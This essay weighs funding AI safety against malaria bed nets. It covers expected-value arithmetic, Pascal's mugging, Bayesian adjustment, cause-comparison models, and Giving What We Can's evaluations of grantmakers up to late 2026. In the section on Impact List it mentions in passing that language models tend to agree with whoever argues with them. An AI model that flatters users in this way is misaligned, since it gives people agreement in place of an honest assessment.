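| Reduction in risk for $1 million | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | $125 |
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | $1,250 |
| 1 in 28 million | 286 | $3,500 (same as vitamin A) |
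| 1 in 44 million | 182 | $5,500 (same as nets) |
| 1 in 100 million | 80 | $12,500 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 8 | $125,000 |

A $1 million grant for AI safety work therefore does more good than the same amount spent on bed nets if it cuts the risk by more than about 1 in 44 million. Nobody can measure whether the grant cuts the risk by that much, or even whether it slightly raises the risk.

One method is to estimate how much the whole field's spending would reduce the risk, then divide to get the effect of each $1 million. Someone might put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% and guess that $10 billion of safety work would remove a hundredth of it. That would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 10 million for each $1 million, and AI safety comes out more than four times better than bed nets. If the same person guesses a thousandth instead, nets come out more than twice as good as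 AI safety, and hardly anyone could explain why they believed one guess over the other.

This method also gives the average cost-effectiveness of the whole $10 billion, but a donor needs the marginal cost-effectiveness, which is the good done by the next dollar. The first projects in a field are probably the best. A commenter on the forum post *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* estimated that AI safety would generally save people now alive more cheaply than GiveWell's charities do, but only for roughly the first $3 billion.

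Other corrections are smaller. Nets mostly save young children, who have more years ahead of them than the average victim of a global catastrophe would. GiveWell also subtracts what would have happened anyway. Its *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date* estimates that 46 million of the 92 million nets GiveWell is paying for in the Congo would not otherwise be distributed. A similar correction might halve the lives credited to an AI safety grant, but the guess about risk can easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

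### Counting people who are not yet born

The calculation so far counts only people alive today, but many effective altruists care about AI risk mainly because of the people who would live in the future. *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk* (Clatterbuck, 2024) defines existential risk as the risk of losing the moral value the future could hold, through extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

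Counting future people raises the number of lives at stake. If humanity would otherwise last long enough for 99 more people to be born for each one alive now, 100 times as many lives are at stake. A grant's cost per life then falls from $12,500 to $125, and AI safety matches bed nets if $1 million cuts the risk by only 1 in 4.4 billion. Some estimates count far more future people. *Introducing Impact List* announced a website, launched in July 2026, that ranks rich philanthropists by the expected good their donations do. The site's "longtermist" settings let the population grow to 8.3 quadrillion, a million times today's, over about 700 million years.

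Such long futures also depend on the assumption that the present is unusually dangerous and that the risk of extinction will later fall to a very low level. Effective altruists call this the "time of perils". If the risk stayed at 10% in every century, humanity could expect to survive about ten more centuries, and avoiding one catastrophe now would gain roughly a thousand years rather than billions. Rethink Priorities (2026), a research organisation that compares causes, largely assumes a time of perils in its model. Laura Duffy, who works on the model, said this was partly to keep the calculation manageable and partly because many people in the field believe it. She acknowledged that the future may not go that way.

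Reducing existential risk looks less cost-effective to donors who leave future people out of the calculation. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* estimates that reducing existential risk in general costs about $10,000 for each year of life it saves. That is cheaper than the extra healthcare rich countries buy, but much more expensive than the best global health programmes. If a bed net programme saves a child for $5,500 and the child lives another 55 years, it costs about $100 for each year of life saved.

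### Pascal's mugging

Expected-value estimates have a weakness that philosophers call Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands $10 and threatens to use magic powers to harm an enormous number of people if you refuse. You think the threat is almost certainly empty, but if you go by expected value, the stranger can always make you pay by naming a large enough number of victims.

In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky reported that numerous people had argued that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best to support. Their reason was that the stakes were so high that any imaginable chance of success was enough. He listed several problems with ranking options by raw estimates. Under this method, someone who could certainly save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit would have to let the child drown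 if they wildly guessed that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. Charities would also have no reason to publish details of their work, since the details might lower the estimate.

In his 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, Karnofsky rejected its supporters' argument that "even an infinitesimal chance that it is right" was reason enough to donate. He noted that the Institute's prominent representatives seemed to reject this argument too. They thought people should support the Institute only if they considered it a strong organisation making strong arguments.

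The usual reply is that the probabilities are not tiny. Many people who work on AI risk put the chance of catastrophe at several per cent or more, and few people would call it a Pascal's mugging to worry about a 10% chance of disaster. The break-even figure of 1 in 44 million is small because $1 million is a small part of what the world could spend on the problem. For a $10 billion programme, the same rate gives 1 in 4,400. A single voter's chance of deciding a national election is also minute, but most people don't think the argument for voting is a trick.

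I find this reply convincing about the danger but less convincing about the value of donating. Past results show how close elections usually are, which gives some evidence for estimating a voter's chance of changing the outcome. Safety grants have no such record, and a donor can't tell from a 10% chance of catastrophe whether a particular institute can do anything about it.

The objection is strongest when the calculation includes the very distant future. If 8.3 quadrillion lives were at stake, a $1 million grant that cut the risk by one in a trillion would save 8,300 lives in expectation, at about $120 each. AI safety would look more cost-effective than bed nets even if the evidence for the grant were almost worthless. If the calculation includes only the present population, the same reduction in risk saves less than a hundredth of a life in expectation, so the donor still needs some reason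 to think the grant will work.

### Shrinking rough estimates

In his 2011 post, Karnofsky also proposed a remedy, which he illustrated with a beer-rating website. The site treats every beer as if it already had ten reviews at the site's average score, 3.66 out of 5. A beer with three five-star reviews therefore scores about 3.97, while one with a hundred five-star reviews scores about 4.88. The more reviews a beer has, the further its score can move from the average.

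Evaluators can treat charities the same way. They start with a prior (a view of how good such charities usually are) and combine it with the estimate, weighting each by its reliability. Dario Amodei, who later helped Open Philanthropy review MIRI, worked out the mathematics for GiveWell.

Let v be the true value of a donation, in any unit. Suppose the prior is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 1. Someone then estimates the value at 100, and the error in that estimate has a standard deviation of s. Bayes' rule says to multiply the prior probability of each v by the probability of getting an estimate of 100 if that v were true. The product is proportional to

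exp(−(v − 1)² ÷ 2) × exp(−(100 − v)² ÷ 2s²)

and it is largest where v − 1 = (100 − v) ÷ s², which gives

v = (s² + 100) ÷ (s² + 1)

The product of two bell curves is another bell curve, so this peak is also the new mean.

| Standard deviation of the error (s) | Weight on the estimate | Adjusted value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 99% | 99.0 |
| 1 | 50% | 50.5 |
| 10 | 1% | about 2 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 1.01 |

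If the prior has a mean of 1, a Bayesian adjustment lowers an estimate of 100 to 50.5 when the estimate is as reliable as the prior, and to about 2 when its error is ten times as wide.

The same formula applies to the mugger's threat. Karnofsky took a prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a claim of size X with an error of about X. The adjusted value is X ÷ (X² + 1), which for large X is a little under 1 ÷ X, so bigger threats count for less. He contrasted this with the common habit of assuming a 99.99% chance that an estimate is worthless. That leaves a value of 0.0001 × X, which still grows without limit as the claim gets bigger, even though the assumption looks cautious.

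Much depends on the shape of the prior. A bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 makes a charity worth 100 practically impossible. Carl Shulman raised a similar objection with his smallpox example. Toby Ord of Giving What We Can agreed in the comments that evaluators should adjust rough estimates, but said a bell curve was the wrong distribution for the mugging. He added that even health programmes don't fit the logarithmic version exactly, because some do harm and others save more money than they cost.

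The width of the prior matters too. Another commenter, David Barry, started from an estimate that a charity treating a parasitic disease saved a life for $100, and assumed that this was among the best 5% of results. If the middle 95% of such charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, the typical one saves a life for about $4,500. If they differ by a factor of ten, it does so for about $260.

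Two donors can apply this formula correctly to the same AI estimate and get different answers, because they use different inputs and neither can prove that theirs are right. Suppose a model's estimate is that AI safety is 40 times as cost-effective as nets. One donor expects AI safety to be about as good as nets, give or take a factor of ten, and thinks the model could also be wrong by a factor of ten. Working in logarithms, as Karnofsky suggested for quantities like these, that donor should settle on about 6 times. A second donor has the same expectation but is more confident in it, give or take a factor of three, and thinks the model could be wrong by a factor of 100. That donor should settle on about 1.2 times.

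Karnofsky knew this, and said he usually preferred stating an intuition openly to putting a formula on it. Amodei commented that maximising expected value might be the right goal, but that explicit calculations of it are usually misleading because they are too hard to do well.

Coverage Critic's *The optimizer's curse & wrong-way reductions* (2019) explains that the option with the highest estimate will tend to disappoint even if every estimate is unbiased, because an option is more likely to come top when its error is favourable. Rough estimates have larger errors, so a speculative cause is more likely to come top by luck than a well-studied one. Coverage Critic also argues against expressing every kind of uncertainty as a precise probability. If that is right, it rules out both the Bayesian remedy and the original calculation.

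GiveWell treats its figures cautiously, using them mainly to check whether a programme clears its funding bar. It wrote in September 2026 that they are not primarily meant for ranking the programmes that clear it. A donor who compares $1,250 for AI safety with $5,500 for nets is using GiveWell's figure in a way GiveWell does not recommend.

AI risk has no agreed funding bar. SoGive, a charity evaluator, once commissioned Nuño Sempere to review ways to set one for existential risk in general. Sempere published the review, *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (2026), on the EA Forum only years later, and by then no longer thought such work was worth the effort, given how funding institutions behave.

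### A recent estimate: $137 per life

Impact List is one of the few current models that put AI safety and global health on the same scale. It measures both in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to a year of life in full health, and counts 80 QALYs as one life. For a risk such as AI, the inputs are the cost of changing its probability by one in a million, the share of the population affected, the effect on each person's welfare, and when the effect starts and ends.

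*Introducing Impact List* describes a site that divides donations among 28 causes, each with its own cost per life saved. With the default settings, which look only 100 years ahead, AI safety work saves a life for $137. That is one-fortieth of GiveWell's figure for bed nets, and it implies that $1 million cuts the risk from AI by nearly 1 in a million. Donations to AI capabilities work count as negative, on the assumption that they lead to deaths.

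These figures come mostly from language models, which the site's creator asked to summarise existing research, much of it by effective altruists. The creator reviewed some of the results and says their quality is uneven. So the $137 figure is not really independent evidence. If effective altruists have been too optimistic about safety work, a summary of their estimates will be too optimistic as well. The site also doesn't separate average from marginal effects, or account for what other donors would have done.

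An exchange in the comments shows how much can depend on classification. The site had put ALLFED, which researches how to feed people after a global disaster, under disaster relief. A commenter argued that it belonged closer to AI risk, citing another evaluator's figure of about $170 per life for similar policy work. The creator then had two language models produce a separate estimate for ALLFED, with little prompting, and published the transcripts. They were reluctant to fully automate the process because language models tend to agree with whoever is arguing with them.

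The estimates differ by a factor of nearly 6,000. At 80 healthy years per life, $137 per life is about $1.70 per healthy year, while *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* gives $10,000. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since the $10,000 covers existential risks in general and leaves out people not yet born. But counting the people born in the next century would explain only a small part of the difference.

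### Measuring something easier

Some evaluators measure a more immediate result instead of estimating the probability of catastrophe. An early example, the Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023), covered three attempts to interest machine learning professionals in safety: a prize competition, and a workshop and a social event at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. The Center estimated the benefit in "quality-adjusted research years" and intended its models only to support decisions.

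This is a sensible way to choose between a prize and a workshop, but to compare either with bed nets, a donor would still have to guess how much a year of research reduces the risk. If a programme produced a year of research for $10,000, that year would have to cut the risk by about 1 in 4.4 billion to match bed nets.

Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch tried something similar for online video in 2025, in Manifund's *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* They began with videos because the data were easy to get and anyone could watch the product, which is not true of most policy work. Their measure was

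(minutes watched × quality of audience × fidelity of message × alignment of message) ÷ cost

Minutes watched came from YouTube and could be checked. The other three factors were judgements, and since the formula multiplies them, doubling any one of them doubles a channel's score.

*Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* accepts the three quality factors but argues that they shouldn't be multiplied by minutes watched if the aim is to get people to act. The formula gives the same score to one person who watches for 1,000 minutes and to 100 people who watch for ten minutes each, though the first may change career and the others may forget the video by the next day. Someone could track viewers into AI safety jobs, as researchers track pupils into work, but would still have to guess what those jobs achieve.

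### Rethink Priorities' models

Rethink Priorities has made the most elaborate attempts. Its first cross-cause model, in 2023, used a Monte Carlo method, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and calculates the result, producing a range of answers. Rethink Priorities (2023) found that the long-run value of reducing existential risk depended mostly on extreme values of a few deeply uncertain inputs, so a few very favourable draws produced most of the average. The leading animal welfare programmes had a much higher expected value than the leading global health ones, with somewhat more uncertainty. Rethink Priorities called the tool inadequate for definitive comparisons.

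In May 2026 it launched a successor model and a fund that gives money away according to the model's results. The model compares eight funds, including GiveWell's All Grants Fund, three animal welfare funds, and Longview Philanthropy's Frontier AI Fund. The comparison has three steps.

1. For each fund, staff simulate what another dollar would achieve, in units that suit the cause, such as years of life saved or years of suffering that a chicken avoids.
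2. Each of 14 "worldviews" turns those results into a score. A worldview is a set of answers to questions such as how much animals matter, how much the distant future counts, and how far to avoid risky bets.
3. The model divides an assumed $200 million among the funds, $2 million at a time. Each fund's score falls as it receives money, because its best projects come first.

Several inputs could change the result a good deal, and one matters less than people expected.

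| Input | What Rethink Priorities chose | What happens if it changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight on effects more than 500 years away | Zero in some worldviews, more in others | Any weight meaningfully above zero gives catastrophic-risk funds very large scores, unless the worldview strongly dislikes risk |
| How far AI undermines work on other causes | A 40% cut to funds outside AI | With a 90% cut, AI gains little, and catastrophic-risk funds as a group lose money |
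| Shares of extinction risk from AI, pandemics and nuclear war | Best guesses | Small changes move a significant part of the budget |
| Treatment of extreme results | One sceptical setting counts the top 2.5% of simulations for less | A different cut-off gives a different allocation |

Marcus Davis, who runs Rethink Priorities, based the 40% on his own judgement and informal conversations with several people who work on AI or on comparing causes, including some at AI laboratories. He explained that raising the figure does little to help the case for AI work because the cut also applies to work on pandemics and nuclear war, and because cautious worldviews count against work that is unlikely to succeed, however poor the alternatives are.

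Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes the sceptical setting for extreme results, which is part of a later version of the model. Like Karnofsky's adjustment, the setting reduces the influence of the most extreme outcomes, but it is cruder because it doesn't account for what the donor believed beforehand. The later version also replaces the single 40% cut with a separate multiplier for each fund, which can be above 1 if AI is likely to make the fund's work more effective.

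The inputs are rough even for better-understood causes such as cage-free campaigns, where the hens can be counted. When the fund made its first payments, of more than $700,000, a commenter asked about the figures for these campaigns. Duffy replied, in comments on Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund*, that the best available estimates were averages of past spending, and that staff had cut one of them by 70% to roughly estimate the effect of the next dollar. Rethink Priorities says on the *Cross-Cause Fund* website that it is less confident in the split among AI, pandemics and nuclear war than in its other allocations.

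### Splitting the money between worldviews

Under a single ranking, every dollar would go to the top option until its returns fell. Rethink Priorities instead practises a form of worldview diversification, which means splitting a budget among several moral and empirical outlooks. Open Philanthropy made the idea well known among effective altruists.

Suppose a donor gives a 50% chance to each of two worldviews. In one, AI safety is 40 times as good as nets, and in the other it is a tenth as good. On average, AI safety is then about 20 times as good as nets, so a donor who maximises expected value gives it everything. A donor who diversifies might give half to each cause. Under maximisation, the worldview with the largest numbers determines the whole allocation, which is the problem with Pascal's mugging again. Diversifying prevents this but has a lower expected value, at least by the donor's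 own figures.

Other methods compromise between the two. Nash bargaining, for example, treats the worldviews as negotiators and chooses the split that maximises the product of their gains. Rethink Priorities used nine methods at launch and six later, and takes a weighted average of their results because philosophers have not agreed on one method. Five of its 14 worldviews, with 30% of the total weight, give no weight to anything more than 100 years away, so the distant future can't determine the whole result.

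Rethink Priorities argues that putting everything into one cause would require extreme confidence about ethics, risk and the effects of one's actions. It also criticises the usual way of diversifying, in which a funder first divides its budget by cause and then looks for the best projects within each. By its count, 98% of effective altruists' research on priorities in 2025 took this approach. The approach can mislead funders because projects within a cause differ enormously, and the cause's general reputation can hide a weak project or a strong one.

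A fixed division of money between causes can also miss trades that would benefit both sides. Health funders might reject a pandemic project that saves slightly too few lives today, although funders concerned with the distant future would value it highly. Those funders might in turn reject a project that health funders would value just as much. If each group funded the project the other valued, both would do better by their own standards.

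Other critics doubt the results. Chris Leong, commenting on the launch, was sceptical of giving 46% to ordinary animal welfare projects when AI might soon transform the world and make those projects irrelevant. Davis answered that the animal funds could change their plans as AI develops. Leong thought organisations were less adaptable than Davis suggested.

Nick Laing worried about who had built the model. Laing wrote that the project involved perhaps hundreds of subjective decisions, that several of the researchers had backgrounds in animal welfare or catastrophic risk, and that none seemed to have a special interest in global health. Davis replied that the project's leader had started out in global health research, that no effective altruist organisation was unbiased on the question, and that critics should point to particular inputs they thought were wrong. That request is fair, and critics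 can meet it because the inputs are published. But it doesn't fully answer Laing, because many of the inputs have no correct value for a critic to cite. The weights on the worldviews are the clearest example. One commenter objected that the model gave 60% to consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter morally, and left out the commenter's preferred theory.

Vasco Grilo suggested spending money on reducing the uncertainty, for instance through research on how to compare welfare across species, before acting on any set of best guesses. Duffy said the model did not yet include such research, though later versions might. For AI, further research could narrow some of the guesses, such as how much safety techniques improve the behaviour of real systems, but it would not settle how much weight a donor should give people who may live a million years from now.

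## How AI safety work came onto public donation lists

Most donors pick from a list that somebody else has checked, rather than building a model or commissioning a review of a research agenda themselves. Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a share of their income, publishes one of the main lists in effective altruism. *GWWC's 2025 charity recommendations* (2025) named ten charities and funds. Six worked on global health, including the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets, two on animal welfare, and two on global catastrophic risks, including those from AI. Giving What We Can also promotes these causes together. Its *April news*, a newsletter for the month of World Malaria Day, described AI safety as "a cause area worth considering" and suggested programmes to support.

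Giving What We Can added AI safety to its recommendations without calculating whether it does more good than malaria nets. Its researchers evaluate the evaluators and grantmakers in each cause area rather than individual charities, decide whose judgement to rely on, and pass on those recommendations. Donors choose the cause, so nobody has to compare causes, which would depend heavily on guesses.

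### Recommended and supported programmes

Giving What We Can's *2025 Inclusion Criteria* (2025) defines two tiers of programmes on the donation platform. Giving What We Can is confident that "recommended" programmes are highly cost-effective, and a vetted evaluator also recommends them. Donors can also give to "other supported" programmes, but the researchers have checked only that these work on a pressing problem and take a reasonable approach.

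Every programme has to fit Giving What We Can's charitable purposes, pose no major risk of accidental harm, and expect at least $25,000 a year through the platform. Supported programmes usually have to pass two of four further tests:

- Evaluators give it enough support.
- It could be the most cost-effective option on some plausible worldview.
- It is itself an evaluator or a fundraiser for effective charities, or helps such giving in some other way.
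- It should raise at least $50,000 a year through the platform.

Giving What We Can's research team thinks that a few supported programmes may be as cost-effective as those it recommends, but that most are probably less so. Organisations can apply to be supported, but not to be recommended. In *Applications open for new supported programs* (2026), the team said it expected to accept only a few, mostly ones with a strong endorsement from an evaluator, and warned applicants that a listing brings in little extra money by itself.

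In the 2025 giving season, Giving What We Can's *Donation platform* listed 13 supported programmes on catastrophic risks alongside the two recommended funds. The research team had evaluated only two grantmakers in the field and recommended both, so the lack of a recommendation for the 13 programmes did not mean that the team had found them weaker.

### A fund that small donors could understand

The Longtermism Fund began as Giving What We Can's idea. In August 2022, *Announcing the Longtermism Fund* (Townsend, Sim and colleagues, 2022) presented it as a fund for people who want to protect the long-term future, which would support work on AI, pandemics and nuclear war. EA Funds already ran the Long-Term Future Fund, but that fund also made small grants that were hard for an outsider to judge. Giving What We Can wanted a fund that paid for larger projects with a case most donors could follow.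 It asked Longview Philanthropy to choose the grants, and wrote the publicity and grant reports itself. The fund did not take open applications at the start.

The fund's first round of grants was small. Giving What We Can reported that the fund gave $70,000 to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a safety research group at the University of California, Berkeley. It also gave $60,000 to SecureBio, which works on pandemics, $30,000 to a team at Rethink Priorities, and $15,000 to a nuclear policy programme.

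At this point, AI work was on the list because of Longview's reputation. Giving What We Can relied on a set of "trusted evaluators" to decide which charities and funds to recommend, and no independent body had examined how those evaluators worked.

### The 2023 evaluations

In 2023, Giving What We Can's research team set out to examine evaluators. It surveyed 16 fundraising organisations, most of them national groups, about which evaluations would help them, and looked at where Giving What We Can's own donors gave. It then chose two evaluators in each of three cause areas. *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023) reports that the team accepted both evaluators in catastrophic risks, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Longtermism Fund. The Longtermism Fund became the Emerging Challenges Fund that November.

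The team then made the list much shorter by removing several charities it had recommended only on a trusted evaluator's word. Giving What We Can's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* explains that Founders Pledge's catastrophic-risk fund had been recommended because Founders Pledge ran it, and that it also lost its place, dropping to "supported", because nobody had evaluated it yet. Since then, the only recommended options for AI safety have been funds.

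Giving What We Can's *Reducing global catastrophic risks* argues that specialised grantmakers are especially useful in a field that changes quickly and where impact is hard to measure, which gave the organisation a reason to prefer funds for AI safety. The drawback is that the donor is several steps from the work, since Giving What We Can trusts Longview, and Longview trusts its advisors to judge the research institute.

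In November 2023 Giving What We Can added its own fund for each cause area, including the Risks and Resilience Fund for catastrophic risks. This fund pools donations and passes them on to whichever grantmakers the team currently relies on, so donors don't have to choose between grantmakers or keep up with changes.

Some readers of Giving What We Can's announcement asked why it was duplicating EA Funds. Sjir Hoeijmakers of the research team answered that EA Funds mostly considered organisations that applied to it and relied on a limited set of grantmakers, whereas the new funds would eventually draw on nearly all the evaluators worth listening to. This never happened in catastrophic risks, where the Risks and Resilience Fund paid the same two funds until both closed.

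Giving What We Can's *Risks and Resilience Fund* split its money equally between two other funds. Between early 2024 and July 2026 it paid out about $1.45 million, £430,000 and €120,000, or a little over $2 million altogether. The payments it lists often reached the two recipients in different months, but from October 2024 onwards their totals match to the cent in all three currencies. The team split the money equally because it had found no reason it could defend for preferring either fund, not because anybody had found the two equally good.

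### What the team checked at Longview

*Evaluation report* (Townsend, 2023) explains how the team reached its verdict on the Emerging Challenges Fund. The team wanted to know how well Longview chose its grants, how cost-effective past grants had been, and how the fund compared with the Long-Term Future Fund.

The team started from a long list of questions it had written for all evaluators. Some were about worldview, such as whose interests an evaluator counts, and others were about method, expertise, incentives and honesty. One good question was how often an evaluator turns down a charity after seriously investigating it, since a grantmaker that never does so is not being very selective. The team had little evidence on this for Longview, because it saw only one case in which Longview had considered a grant thoroughly and then not made it.

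Longview gave the team these private documents:

- some information on every grant the fund had made, with almost the full reasoning for several of them and only the version written for donors for the rest
- part or all of the reasoning behind six other Longview grants or investigations, with follow-up documents for several
- its internal description of the grant process, its questionnaires for grantees and an annotated list of its advisors.

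The report describes two grants without naming the recipients. The first, from the fund, was for technical work. Another funder had referred it to Longview, which consulted two independent advisors whom the team considered about as well qualified as anyone could be. Longview had also made later payments depend on the first year's results. The team found no significant gaps in the reasoning, but it had no experience in that technical area and accepted most of the key premises on the word of Longview and its advisors.

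The second grant is better evidence. Longview had made it several years earlier, outside the fund, to an organisation the team knew. The team could check Longview's written forecasts of what the grantee would achieve against public information, and the grantee had done at least as well as predicted. The team also noticed that Longview had recorded nothing negative about the people it was funding, which suggested the assessment was a little one-sided.

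Longview's process had other weaknesses. It made forecasts for only some grants, and at that time checked them only when it renewed a grant. It had no metric for how much good a grant did and no fixed standard for funding one. It ranked the available options informally and funded the top ones. Longview argued that it made few enough grants to keep them all in mind and that the time needed to maintain a metric was better spent investigating, which the team found persuasive.

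Fungibility was a more serious complication. The fund openly gave to projects that another funder, such as Open Philanthropy or a rich donor advised by Longview, might have paid for anyway. If so, the value of a small donor's gift depends on what those funders do with the money it frees. Townsend therefore looked at Longview's grantmaking as a whole and at how well it coordinated with other funders. The team saw plenty of indirect signs of coordination but did not check any detailed example.

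The team spent about 10 researcher-days on each evaluator, or two people working for a week, and much of that went to planning and correspondence. Townsend wrote that neither researcher had deep expertise in catastrophic risks, that experts in the field often disagree about whether a grant does good or harm, and that the team should have consulted outside experts before the review stage. Readers would have to trust the team's judgement to a significant extent, because the team could not publish details of the grants.

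The team was also judging a fund that Giving What We Can had created and publicised, so the evaluators were not independent, despite some sensible precautions. Townsend disclosed the connection near the top of the report, and Giving What We Can handed over the fund's communications partway through the evaluation. The report also criticises the public grant reports that Giving What We Can had written, because they left out the arguments against each grant that Longview had recorded internally.

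### Whether every evaluator faced the same test

Giving What We Can has since published two more rounds, so its verdict on Longview can be compared with the others.

| Evaluator | Year | What the team looked at | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GiveWell | 2023 and 2025 | Cost-effectiveness models; in 2025, one top charity and two grants in detail | Recommended both times |
| Founders Pledge's health fund | 2024 | Whether grants beat the fund's own bar, ten times the value of giving cash | Not recommended |
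| Happier Lives Institute | 2025, after an unfinished attempt in 2023 | Whether its picks rival GiveWell's for donors who care most about improving lives | Not recommended |
| EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund | 2023 | Quality of its least promising recent grants and of its decisions | Recommended |
| Animal Charity Evaluators' charity list | 2023 and 2024 | Whether the good done by extra money decides who gets recommended | Not recommended either time |
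| Animal Charity Evaluators' grants programme | 2023 and 2024 | How its grants compare with the Animal Welfare Fund's | Recommended in 2024, after improvements |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 2023 | Applicants, selection process, room for more funding | Recommended |
| Emerging Challenges Fund | 2023 | Selection process, reasoning behind some grants | Recommended |

The team asked broadly the same question each time, which was whether donors to the cause could do clearly better elsewhere. It had first planned to ask whether an evaluator reliably found the most cost-effective opportunities, but outside reviewers objected that no evaluator could claim to do this if the wording was taken literally.

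How hard it is to be recommended depends on the competition. In global health, a newcomer has to match GiveWell. When Giving What We Can turned down the Happier Lives Institute, the Institute replied that it had been measured against the leader of its field and had done better than it expected. The two catastrophic-risk funds had no established leader to beat, and Giving What We Can's team hadn't examined any alternatives, which made the condition "We don't know of any clearly better alternative" much easier to satisfy.

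Founders Pledge lost a recommendation for its health fund partly because it had written down estimates that a reviewer could check. Giving What We Can's *Our 2024 evaluations of evaluators* (2024) reports errors and poorly justified inputs in some of the fund's rough calculations, which could push grants below the bar of ten times the value of cash. Longview could not have failed in this way because it had neither a bar nor a metric. The departure of the senior researcher who ran the health fund and a lack of internal checking also counted against Founders Pledge.

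Animal Charity Evaluators' list failed the team's evaluation because the team wasn't convinced that marginal cost-effectiveness played a large enough part in how the charities were chosen. For catastrophic risks, the team said it could not usefully compare the marginal cost-effectiveness of the two funds, and recommended both.

The team also re-examined GiveWell and Animal Charity Evaluators, but never the catastrophic-risk funds. In late 2025 it named both funds as priorities for re-evaluation, but they were closing by the time it was ready to start. So for nearly three years, its recommendations of them were based on about 10 researcher-days each.

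Giving What We Can, Longview and EA Funds were all projects of one legal entity, Effective Ventures. In the first round, in 2023, the team accepted all three evaluators that belonged to Effective Ventures but only one of the three outsiders, GiveWell. When a commenter asked what would happen if the team judged a sister project inadequate, Hoeijmakers acknowledged the conflict of interest but said there was no pressure to recommend EA Funds, and pointed to the criticisms in the team's reports. The report on the Long-Term Future Fund, for instance, criticised its slow replies to applicants and its thin records of why it made grants. Six cases are too few to show favouritism, and the team did accept Animal Charity Evaluators' grants programme a year later.

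A relative standard is defensible because someone who has already decided to give to AI safety needs to know the best available option, and hearing that malaria charities have better evidence doesn't help them. But a recommendation in one column of the list then means something weaker than a recommendation in another, and donors still choosing between causes could easily miss this. Giving What We Can's *Best Charities* opens with the claim that "thousands of hours of rigorous research" support the charities it lists, and describes catastrophic risks only as hard to measure. Giving What We Can is more candid on a separate page about the cause area, where it calls catastrophic risk the least tractable of its high-priority causes and says the evidence is weaker than for the others. It should include that caveat next to the donate button.

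### Both funds close

In 2026 both recommended funds announced they were closing. EA Funds replaced the Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund under new managers, and Longview decided to stop running a public fund.

The reason given in Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* is that a public fund covering several causes takes sustained time and attention, and Longview thinks it is better at advising major donors. Since 2022 the fund had collected money from more than 2,000 donors and granted more than $3.5 million. Up to around $1 million of that came through the Risks and Resilience Fund, depending on how much of that fund's money Longview had already spent. This was a small sum for the work involved, given that Longview advises very rich people. Longview suggested that its donors switch to the Risks and Resilience Fund, but said that it had not evaluated that fund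 in depth and that the fund had previously given money to the Emerging Challenges Fund.

Giving What We Can now had no vetted grantmaker in the field. In *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026), it wrote that it had wanted to complete several evaluations in 2026 and had approached eight candidates, but only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was available and ready. The team decided that its 2023 verdict on the Long-Term Future Fund did not carry over to that fund's successor, because the people and the scope had changed. This is consistent with how it treated Founders Pledge's health fund after a key person left. Giving What We Can's *Transformative AI Fund* lists the new fund as supported, and the team expects to evaluate it in early 2027, once the fund has made some grants.

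What happens to a donation to the Risks and Resilience Fund depends on when it arrived:

| When the donation arrived | Where the money goes |
| --- | --- |
| Before October 2026 | To the two closing funds, for their final grant rounds in late 2026 |
| From October 2026, if the nuclear fund passes | Probably a share to the nuclear fund; the rest waits for the evaluations of early 2027 |
| From October 2026, if the nuclear fund fails | All of it waits for those evaluations |
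| From the second quarter of 2027 | Back to quarterly payments, if the team finds grantmakers it can rely on |

The team hoped to have a result for the nuclear fund by December 2026. On 5 December it had not announced one, and its list of recommendations did not include the fund. Even if the fund passed, it would do little for donors interested in AI. Giving What We Can's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* describes grants for war games, briefings for policymakers and research on avoiding escalation, and mentions AI mainly as something that could confuse leaders in a crisis. For now, the recommended list contains no outside fund that pays for AI safety work, only Giving What We Can's own fund, which is holding new money until it finds somewhere to send it.

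Giving What We Can argues that waiting is better than making a less informed choice sooner. A delay of about six months does little harm if it leads to a better grantmaker, and the team is right not to extend an old verdict to new people. But many donors give to AI safety because they think the next few years are decisive, and some grants are much less useful after a deadline has passed. For those who don't want to wait, the team points to the Transformative AI Fund, the nuclear fund and Founders Pledge's fund, though it does not yet recommend any of them.

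The public appeals were less clear about the gap. In September 2026, on a page for viewers of the video channel Rational Animations, Giving What We Can advertised the Risks and Resilience Fund, told readers that donations go out quarterly, and said that its team "only recommends the ones whose methodologies stand up". Viewers who gave a month later gave to a fund that had no such grantmaker and whose next quarterly payment was not due until spring.

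If the 2027 evaluations find nobody suitable, the research team expects to choose projects itself, after consulting experts. It has avoided doing so since 2023, when it described its own expertise in the area as limited.

### What Founders Pledge recommends

Founders Pledge investigates individual AI organisations, and anyone can give to its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund through Giving What We Can's platform. In 2023, Townsend hoped to evaluate that fund the following year, but the team examined Founders Pledge's health fund instead and has not yet evaluated the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund.

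AI is only part of what the fund supports. Founders Pledge counted 15 grantees and $10.8 million in contributions to its catastrophic-risk programme in 2025, including some gifts made outside the fund. It called itself one of the largest funders of unofficial diplomacy on catastrophic risks. Its *GCR Fund Impact Report* describes this diplomacy as dialogue among retired officials, experts and civil society leaders, who can keep talking when governments are in crisis.

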